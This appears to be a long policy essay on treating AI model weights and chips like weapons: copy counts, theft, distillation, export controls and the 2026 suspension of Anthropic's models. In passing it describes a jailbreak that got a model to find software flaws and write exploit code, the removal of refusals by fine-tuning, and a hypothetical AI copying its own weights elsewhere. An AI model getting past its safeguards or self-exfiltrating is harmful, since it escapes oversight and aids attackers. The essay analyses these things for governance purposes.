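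Theft is also harder to notice. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in a plant's accounts, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Computer logs might record the copying, but a skilled intruder may be able to alter them.

Unlike copying the weights, running the model ties up chips for every copy. A government that wants to control AI systems the way it controls weapons therefore has to watch both how many people or states hold the weights and how many copies each of them runs.

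Controls on model weights and controls on chips can fail in different ways. One leak of the weights is enough to defeat control over them, because a thief with the complete file has as good a model as its developer. Leaks of chips do damage roughly in proportion to their size, so a state that smuggles in 1% more chips can run about 1% more copies.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would take up one terabyte if each parameter were stored in one byte. That file would fit on a portable drive. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could send the file's 8 trillion bits in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

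To run the model, the owner loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Suppose one loaded set of weights needs 16 accelerators and serves 100 work streams at once, each a single task or conversation. The streams can share the weights because each needs only its own record of the text so far. An owner with 100,000 accelerators can load 6,250 sets and run 625,000 streams, while a thief with the same file and 160 accelerators can load ten sets and run 1,000.

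Anyone setting a limit on copies would have to define what counts as a copy. The larger owner has 6,250 copies if an inspector counts loaded sets, or 625,000 if the inspector counts streams. Streams are the better measure of what the owner can do, because each one does a separate piece of work.

The assumptions about size are realistic. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has one trillion parameters. vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide from a software project for running models, gives 16 chips as the minimum for running it on common hardware at one byte per parameter. Owners can shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* lists a later version at about 2 terabytes with two bytes per parameter and about 594 gigabytes with half a byte. The smaller file would take about eight minutes to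 send and fits on a single machine with eight chips. The newer Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and AMD ran it on eight of its recent chips. Sixteen chips is therefore a reasonable figure for 2025 and somewhat high for the newest hardware.

The figure of 100 streams is harder to check because it depends on the work. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, may have to reread a lot of text at every step. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* gives test results for this kind of work, with a typical input of 64,000 tokens. Sixteen of the company's B200 chips served 64 streams, each producing about 55 tokens a second. Thirty-two of the older H200 chips served 48 streams at about the same speed.

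Short questions take much less computation to answer. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test in which 128 H200 chips produced 288,000 tokens a second from inputs of 2,000 tokens and answers of 100. That output would equal 5,760 streams running at 50 tokens a second each. The true number at that speed would probably be lower, because engineers reach such totals by processing many requests together, which slows each one down.

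| Basis | Streams per 16 chips | With 160 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 100 | 1,000 | 625,000 |
| Long agent tasks, B200 chips (NVIDIA) | 64 | 640 | 400,000 |
| Long agent tasks, H200 chips (NVIDIA) | 24 | 240 | 150,000 |
| Short questions, H200 chips, at 50 tokens a second (LMSYS) | 720 | 7,200 | 4,500,000 |

The illustration overestimates the number of copies for long agent tasks and underestimates it for short questions. The two H200 estimates differ by a factor of 30, so a limit on chips would not precisely determine the number of copies. It would more reliably determine the ratio between two rivals. With equally good chips and software, the owner of 100,000 chips runs 625 times as many streams as the owner of 160, whatever the work.

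Large owners may also get more output from each chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs its models, with groups of 32 chips processing inputs and groups of 144 generating answers. The chips that generate answers average 1,850 tokens a second each. One group of each kind takes 176 chips, so someone with 160 would have to use a smaller, probably less efficient arrangement.

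These figures don't measure how many human workers the streams could replace. At 55 tokens a second, a model writes about 40 words a second, far faster than any person, but it may waste much of that text on mistakes. A future AGI might also be larger than Kimi K2 or need to work much longer on each problem.

### Chips and fissile material

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and the amount matters for both because more fissile material can make a bigger explosion and more compute generally makes a more capable AI system.

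*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares chips to centrifuges rather than uranium, because a chip processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium, and remains available afterwards. A data centre then corresponds to an enrichment plant, and training a model to enriching the uranium. By this account, chips may even be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

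The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of those chips. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which names both firms, argues that chips are far more manageable than uranium because their makers can build controls into them. For instance, a chip could carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would cap the size of any cluster.

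A detector at a port can pick up some smuggled nuclear material, but AI chips are not radioactive, and a crate of them gives off nothing to distinguish it from other electronics. Chips also have no threshold equivalent to the IAEA's significant quantity. Ten more chips allow a few more streams, and the danger grows gradually, if at all.

Peaceful use is also harder to separate from military use. A country can run nuclear power stations on imported fuel without the enrichment or reprocessing plants that a bomb requires. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that AI has no such dividing line, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A data centre could switch from one use to the other as soon as someone typed a new instruction.

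Controls on chips may become more effective over time, however. Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, so a state that has acquired enough for a bomb can keep it. AI chips wear out or become outdated within several years. A state that lost access to new chips could keep using its old ones, but they would become less and less useful compared with a rival's.

### Weights compared with bomb designs and pathogens

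Chips are enough like fissile material to suggest ways a government might limit how many copies of a model can run. Weights need another precedent, and bomb designs are the obvious candidate because they too are information. In 1979 the US government persuaded a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

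A design has never been enough to make a bomb. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design one from public sources, and within three years they had a credible design. They could not have built it without plutonium. Released weights give their holder much more than a design does, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges. They let someone with moderate technical skill skip the enormous cost of training. If training is like enrichment, published weights are like enriched uranium that anyone can copy, and no such material has ever existed.

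Pathogens are a closer match for AI systems because they multiply, and American laboratory rules reflect this. A researcher may keep a small amount of ricin without registering, since ricin is a toxin and doesn't reproduce. But a laboratory must register to hold any amount of live Ebola virus, and the government vets each person who will have access to it.

Those rules are a fairly good model for protecting weights. They focus on the holder because the quantity held matters little when the holder can always make more. But they depend on the holder obeying the law, so they would do nothing about a hostile government that already had a copy.

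A pathogen is much harder to use than a model file. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it killed no one because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. Someone who downloads a model can follow a published guide to run it. But a contagious disease, unlike a stored copy of a model, spreads without further help from whoever released it. An AI system that managed to copy its own weights onto other people's computers would behave more like an infection, though it would still need suitable chips wherever it spread.

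The pathogen comparison also leads to different policies. Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that most AI risk lacks the features of nuclear arsenals, which belong to a few states, sit in known places and are controlled through chains of command. He wants the United States and China to build an early-warning system rather than rely on a hotline between leaders. Early warning is useful against accidents and misuse by small groups, but it would do little to restrain a government that deliberately ran as many copies as it could.

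### Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States has already tried to control encryption software as a weapon. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and for decades its main users were armies and spies. At the start of the 1990s, strong encryption was on the US munitions list along with tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a State Department licence, which they could usually get only for weak versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped opponent to try them all.

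In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon appeared on computers abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting munitions without a licence, though even a conviction would not have brought back the copies. They dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

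The rules also treated the same text differently depending on whether it was on paper or on disk. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a textbook on cryptography but not a disk holding the source code printed in the book. PGP's supporters made use of this difference. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, and two years later volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

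In 1995, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the government for the right to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in 1999, then withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government was changing the rules. In 2000, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech.

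By then few businesses supported the controls. Foreign firms were selling strong encryption that American firms could not export, and online shops needed it to protect credit card numbers. President Clinton had moved most civilian encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000 his administration let companies sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a technical review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified the government.

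The 1990s controls on encryption probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products by several years, but they could not keep it from anyone determined to have it. That is a discouraging precedent for controls on published weights. It is less discouraging for weights that a developer keeps secret, because a good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but nobody can write out the weights of a leading model without training one. Governments can also restrict the expensive chips that large models need, whereas encryption ran on any home computer.

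Nobody is likely to smuggle weights out as a book either. The one-terabyte file in the worked example would fill more than 600 million pages if printed at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters a page. It is less clear whether American courts would protect weights as they protected source code, since people cannot read weights to learn how a program works.

The first American export rule for model weights exempted all published weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes the rule, issued in January 2025, which required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted any secret model less powerful than the best published one, presumably because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. The Commerce Department did not think any existing model met the criteria at the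 time. The rule was part of a larger framework on the spread of AI, which the department never enforced and rescinded in November 2026.

### Can control rest on the chips?

Klyman and Piliero argue against controlling software the way nuclear material is controlled. Moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists between countries is hard to hide, but very little can stop an openly released model from spreading. Users can also cheaply remove its safety restrictions with some further training. The history of arms control gives this objection some support. Perry World House notes that several physical weapons are subject to binding treaties, while states have agreed at most to informal arrangements for technologies such as computer networks and automation.

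However, Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control compute. Supporters of AI controls can therefore concede the point about software and still limit the running of copies by restricting access to chips. The historical record is weaker evidence against this approach, since automation never depended on a part that only a few companies could make.

A government can also control access to a model while only the developer holds its weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable the models for every customer. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice. The order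 was legally new because it treated giving someone access to a model as an export.

One letter made Fable, a leading model, unavailable around the world for about three weeks. Access returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* contrasts this with the leading Chinese models, which customers can download and run wherever they like. The same letter to the developer of a downloadable model would not affect copies that customers already had.

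In November 2026 the department extended its controls on the chips that run such copies. It had long restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, under earlier official guidance, renting out computing capacity did not count as an export. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a company.

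The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At the rate NVIDIA measured for long agent tasks, 750 H200s would run about 1,100 streams of a model like Kimi K2.6. That is far fewer than a large AI company can run, so the rule should somewhat hinder a Chinese company that wants to run a model abroad at scale. A company that needs only a thousand streams could stay below the threshold. It might also rent from several data centres, since the rule combines their capacity only when they share resources or work.

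A small number of copies may be enough for some of the worst uses. A state that wants to outproduce a rival in research needs to run many copies at once, so a shortage of chips would hold it back. Someone looking for a flaw in power grid software might need only a few hundred. Chip controls are therefore better suited to limiting a race to run the most copies than to addressing the danger that a hostile group will get any copy at all.

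Even for large numbers, the controllers would need to know where the chips are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an unanswered question how many AI chips a new monitoring regime could not quickly locate. Some may be in sensitive military facilities, where no government will readily admit foreigners.

Improvements in software would also weaken the controls. If a better method allowed four chips to do the work of 16, the thief in the worked example could run 4,000 streams instead of 1,000 with the same chips. To maintain the same limit, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* therefore expects chip controls to affect when an ability becomes widely available more than whether it does. It recommends using the delay to build defences with the large,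 well-monitored computers that governments can still control.

Controls built into the chips might lengthen the delay, but they will take years to arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to put them into enough of the world's chips. The paper warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few companies for much longer than that. Chips sold in the meantime would lack the controls, and anyone who already had the weights could keep running the model on those chips.

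## How could a hostile state get a copy, and can that be prevented?

The argument for weapons-style control assumes that a hostile state may obtain a copy of the system. That state has five ways to get its rival's best model or something close to it. It can steal the weights, train its own model on the answers of the rival's model (a technique called distillation), download weights that developers publish, pay for access to a model that stays on the developer's computers, or develop a system independently.

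| Route | What the state obtains | How soon | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | The complete model | Possibly before release | Chips to run it; the next version |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | Probably months after release | A good model to start from; chips to train and run it |
| Published weights | A complete but slightly older model | On the day of publication | Chips to run it; the newest abilities |
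| Purchased access | Use of the model, with its safeguards | On release | The weights; any guarantee that access will continue |
| Independent development | A model of its own | Months to years | Enough chips for training; the rival's unpublished methods |

The timings are rough, and those for theft and distillation are little better than guesses. Purchased access is the only route for which a state doesn't need its own chips, because the developer runs the model. It is also the only route the developer can cut off afterwards.

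### Stealing the weights

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how AI developers could protect their weights from theft. It chose weights because they contain the results of a developer's spending on data, chips and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, but could perhaps work that out from the weights.

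RAND cites leaks of model weights from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases, someone with legitimate access apparently passed the files on, and foreign spies do not seem to have been involved.

The study set out five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop opportunistic attempts by professionals. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. The levels rest on the judgement of experts, who sometimes disagreed sharply. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, about which attackers could carry out which kinds of attack.

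Developers rarely say which level they have reached. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, while a few had perhaps begun on level 4 and some were much further behind. This was her own impression, but she was well placed to judge because she helps lead a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to be able to reach level 5 by about 2028. In the same month, Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its newest model, but the standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. On this evidence, a determined major power could probably have stolen a leading model in 2025. Security may have improved since, but level 5 was years away even on the group's own schedule.

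Developers have described their safeguards against misuse in more detail in 2026, but these are separate from protections against theft. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, watch each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found these safeguards extraordinarily strong. They would not hinder someone who stole the weights, because the thief could run the model without the classifiers, and a little further training would remove most of the model's own refusals.

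The size of the file helps defenders somewhat, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than one of a few pages. Most employees also have no need to read the weights directly, so a developer can let them use the model through software that doesn't allow copying. Limits on outgoing traffic would slow a thief down. The one-terabyte file in the earlier example took 13 minutes to transfer on a fast connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 million bits a second, the transfer would take more than nine days, long enough that someone might notice.

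Level 5 may require much more, such as disconnecting the computers from the internet. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could still serve customers at that level. A government that kept a model for its own use could therefore guard it better than a company that sells access to millions of people. But a company would lose its income if it stopped selling access, so it is unlikely to stop unless a government compels or pays it.

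Research methods are even harder to protect. An improvement to training might be only a few lines of code, and an engineer can memorize an architecture. Thiergart says that an engineer at Google, widely regarded as a leader in security, took more than 500 documents on chip design. A state that steals methods doesn't get a working model, and it would need large numbers of chips to apply them. But the methods may stay useful longer than weights, because the state can use them in every model it trains afterwards.

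### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

The Soviet Union got the design of the atomic bomb from people who worked on it. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb. Neither knew about the other, so Moscow could check one man's reports against the other's. Fuchs handed over a detailed description in June 1945, a month before the first test. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was a close copy of the American one. That summer, American intelligence still thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953.

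Los Alamos had fences, armed guards and mail censors, but Fuchs and Hall had permission to be inside. The project's military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted to keep scientists ignorant of one another's work. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, let them discuss it because they solved problems faster that way. AI companies face the same choice, and Thiergart thinks that the strict compartments usual in secret government programmes would reduce their productivity too much. Excluding foreigners would have kept out Fuchs, a German-born British citizen, but not Hall, who came from New York.

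Toby Ord drew the lesson for AI that even security this good would not keep a rival far behind. The Soviet case supports his view that secrets leak, but gives less support to the idea that a rival then catches up quickly. The Soviet Union had a good description of the bomb four years before it had one, because its engineers still had to find scarce uranium and build a reactor and a plant to make plutonium. Historians often estimate that spying saved them only a year or two.

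A thief who steals an AI model faces no such delay, because a file of weights is the finished product, whereas Fuchs supplied instructions for building a weapon. A state that already had suitable chips could be running a stolen model within days. A state with few chips would still have to build the industry needed to use what it had stolen, roughly as the Soviet Union did in 1945. Ord's lesson therefore applies more strongly to AI than to the bomb if the rival has plenty of chips, and perhaps less strongly if it doesn't.

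The Soviet success also depended on sympathisers. Fuchs and Hall acted mainly from conviction, and the Soviet Union was an American ally at the time. Germany, which had no such sympathisers at Los Alamos, seems to have learned very little. A hostile state today might find few sympathisers inside an AI company, but it could still bribe or threaten employees, or try to break into the company's computers without recruiting anyone.

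### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities, and the developer doesn't need the first model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale distillation attacks". Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the three companies had conducted over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's figures in ARY News' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of massive 'distillation' attack on Claude* (2026), MiniMax accounted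 for 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

If each of the sixteen million exchanges came to 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, almost 500 times as many. The exchanges could have been much longer, and good examples of reasoning are more useful for training than ordinary web text. Still, distillation on this scale can only improve a model that someone has already trained at great expense. According to ARY News, Anthropic said that large-scale distillation requires substantial computing resources, and gave this as a reason to restrict China's access to chips.

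According to a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic said in June that people connected with Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign against it so far. On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned about Chinese distillation. They named the four companies that Anthropic had accused, as well as StepFun and Z.AI, and listed OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as targets along with Claude.

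China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called the accusation baseless, defended distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the warning as smears. Earlier, after the Alibaba accusation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who saw an attempt to "kick away the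 ladder" from under a rival.

Both sides have an interest in their version. The figures for the number of accounts come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and has long favoured export restrictions on China. The Chinese side replies that everyone distils, which may well be true but doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts. It is also unclear how much the Chinese models gained, since all six companies have their own engineers and chips and would have made progress anyway.

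A developer can limit distillation by closing suspicious accounts or by withholding its best model. Withholding the model is far more reliable, because nobody can distil a model they cannot query. It would also leave the weights as the main target for a foreign intelligence service.

### How quickly does a stolen copy lose its value?

A state that can accept being a few months behind doesn't need to steal a model, because it can download an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best models of any kind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates a gap of four to seven months for cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

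These estimates also suggest roughly how much a state would gain from a theft. If it stole a model on the day of release and needed two weeks to get it running, it could use the model for about three and a half months before one just as good was available to download. A spy who took the model two months before release would add about two months to that. This is a modest gain for a major intelligence operation, but a spy who remained in place could steal each new version as it appeared, so the state would never fall behind.

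A stolen copy keeps its capabilities as it ages, however. If a model can help its owner make a nerve agent, it can still do so five years later, when much better models exist. It loses value only when its owner is competing with someone who has a newer model. In cyber operations, for instance, defenders with a newer model may find and fix the flaws that the older one can exploit. The copy's age therefore matters a good deal in a race between two states, but hardly at all to a group that wants to commit a single atrocity.

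The four months could also become more valuable if AI systems began to speed up AI research. In Shulman and Armstrong's hypothetical case, research runs twenty times faster than before, so four months would equal more than six and a half years at the old pace. A state that could only download published models would be too far behind to catch up. Even a stolen copy would help it only if it had the chips to run enough research of its own.

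The lag could also change, because it depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, and a company may stop when its models become valuable or dangerous enough. Even then, a state with its own developers would keep whatever they had built. The open-weight lag is also a crude guide to independent development, at least for China, since Chinese companies trained many of the best published models. But some of those companies may have distilled American models, and they may have better models that they haven't published.

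### Export controls on weights and chips

The US rule of January 2025 on exporting unpublished model weights was an attempt to reduce the risk of theft. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, held in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that storing an advanced model anywhere abroad made theft more likely, even in an allied country with good controls of its own. But American companies wanted to keep copies near their foreign customers to serve them well. The bureau therefore required a licence for every destination and planned to allow storage abroad only under strict security.

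Such a rule requires a company to get a licence before moving its own weights, and it can make that company improve its security. It does not bind a foreign spy, who would take the weights without a licence. The rule would also have done nothing about theft from a data centre in the United States.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule of 19 November 2026 repealed most of the framework and removed the category the department had created for model weights.

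The controls on chips are still in force and have become stricter. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that before November, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated. The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. American companies in these five countries are exempt if their suppliers report the sales.

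The same rule introduced the limit, described in the previous section, on renting computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre that already serves such customers above the limit has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The department will consider applications case by case. National Law Review adds that exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and that a refusal to provide this information is a warning sign. The Vanguard USA notes that the rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend things to their users.

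These controls apply to every route in the table except purchased access to a model. A state with few chips can train fewer models, distil less, and run fewer copies of any model it steals or downloads. But the supplier groups' experience with smuggling suggests that some chips will get through, and a few hundred are enough to run a useful number of copies.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

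In June 2026 the US government tried to control purchased access. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

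The government learned of this and took it seriously. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an official who said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the 12 June order described in the previous section. It required a licence for any foreign user, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and shut off both models for everyone.

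Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never before used one to exclude every foreigner.

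The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is poorly suited to a worldwide order, which also covers people with no apparent link to those services, such as an accountant in Canada.

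Lawyers disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since the weights stayed in the United States while customers abroad sent questions and got answers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. Gizmodo quotes a former adviser to the department who thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover ordinary use of the models. Lawfare was more sympathetic and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, because American law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

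The government might argue that selling access to a model amounts to handing over the technology if a customer can extract the model's abilities by asking it enough questions, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that this argument would probably fail. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of that code. The same reasoning should apply to a model, from which a customer can extract even less.

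Members of Congress also questioned the procedure, asking in a letter on 18 June whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public as the 2018 act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The head of the export bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

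The order ended through negotiation. Anthropic tested the reported jailbreak on other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting the company. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests.

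On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos return to a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). He wrote in the letter allowing this that the department had assessed the risk of diversion and that suitable safeguards were in place (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls but gave no criteria for doing so.

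The order shows that a government can cut off purchased access within hours if it is willing to cut off its own citizens and allies too. A ban on foreigners alone would be much easier to evade. If Anthropic is right that Chinese companies opened 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a hostile intelligence service could presumably open some too. Neither ban would affect a state that had already stolen the weights or was content to use a published model.

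### Is delay worth having?

Klyman and Piliero argue that nonproliferation is the wrong framework for AI because governments cannot stop a published model from spreading or separate its peaceful uses from its dangerous ones. The open-weight lag adds to their case. Only nine states have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the NPT took effect, partly because of the treaty. But if anyone with enough chips can download the best model from a few months ago, a policy of keeping the technology from those who don't have it has very little time to work.

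Supporters of controls can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a delay is useful, even if the models are certain to spread. The unnamed official in June made this argument when they said that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences. Anthropic gives Mythos to defenders first for a similar reason. If hostile states will have an equally good model in four to seven months, operators of power grids and banks have about that long to find and repair their own weaknesses.

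Whether a few months is long enough depends on the danger. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, though hospitals and small utilities may take years to install the fix. Defences against a new disease take longer, because somebody has to develop and manufacture vaccines. A few months would make little difference there unless governments had started preparing well before the model existed.

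Delay can also hurt defenders. For two weeks in June, Anthropic's customers who protect networks lost a tool they could have used to find flaws. A rival with its own comparable model would have lost nothing. Controls that hold back only the hostile state are better, and limits on chips come closer to that than an order to switch off a model.

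## Why might whoever holds the system run copies without limit?

Guards and export controls affect who can run an AI system, but the owner still decides how many copies to run. Three incentives favour running more. Copies can earn a profit, they can give a state a military advantage, and a state may fear that a rival is running more copies than it is. An agreement between rivals could ease that fear, but it would not make copies less profitable.

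### What a copy earns

An owner who wants profit should start another copy whenever its work is worth more than the chips and electricity it uses. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour, including its share of the purchase price. In the earlier worked example, 16 chips served 100 streams, so each stream costs 32 cents an hour. The owner gives the most valuable work to the first streams, and later ones get whatever is left. With hypothetical values for that work, the sums might look like this:

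| Streams already running | Value of one more, per hour | Cost per hour | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10.00 | $0.32 | $9.68 |
| 10,000 | $3.20 | $0.32 | $2.88 |
| 100,000 | $1.00 | $0.32 | $0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.32 | $0.32 | $0.00 |

This owner stops at a million streams. Profit alone therefore doesn't lead anyone to run copies without limit, but the profitable number rises as chips improve. If the cost per stream fell by half and the value of extra work kept declining at the same rate, the owner would run about four million streams.

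A finance ministry has reason to welcome more copies but to resist more warheads. A stream added when 100,000 are already running makes nearly $6,000 in a year of continuous work, enough to run two more streams for the next year. A warhead earns nothing, whether it is a country's first or its ten-thousandth, and the government has to pay every year to guard and maintain it.

AI companies use much of their compute for work that brings in no immediate income. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Only 27%, about $2.4 billion, went to serving paying customers, and the rest went to training, research, free users and other uses. OpenAI may burn through $45 billion in cash this year, on expected revenue of $35 billion. These figures don't show whether each paid copy covers its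 own cost, but the companies seem to be spending heavily in the hope of later profit, so the current value of a copy's work explains only part of what they do.

### Military advantage and fear of a rival

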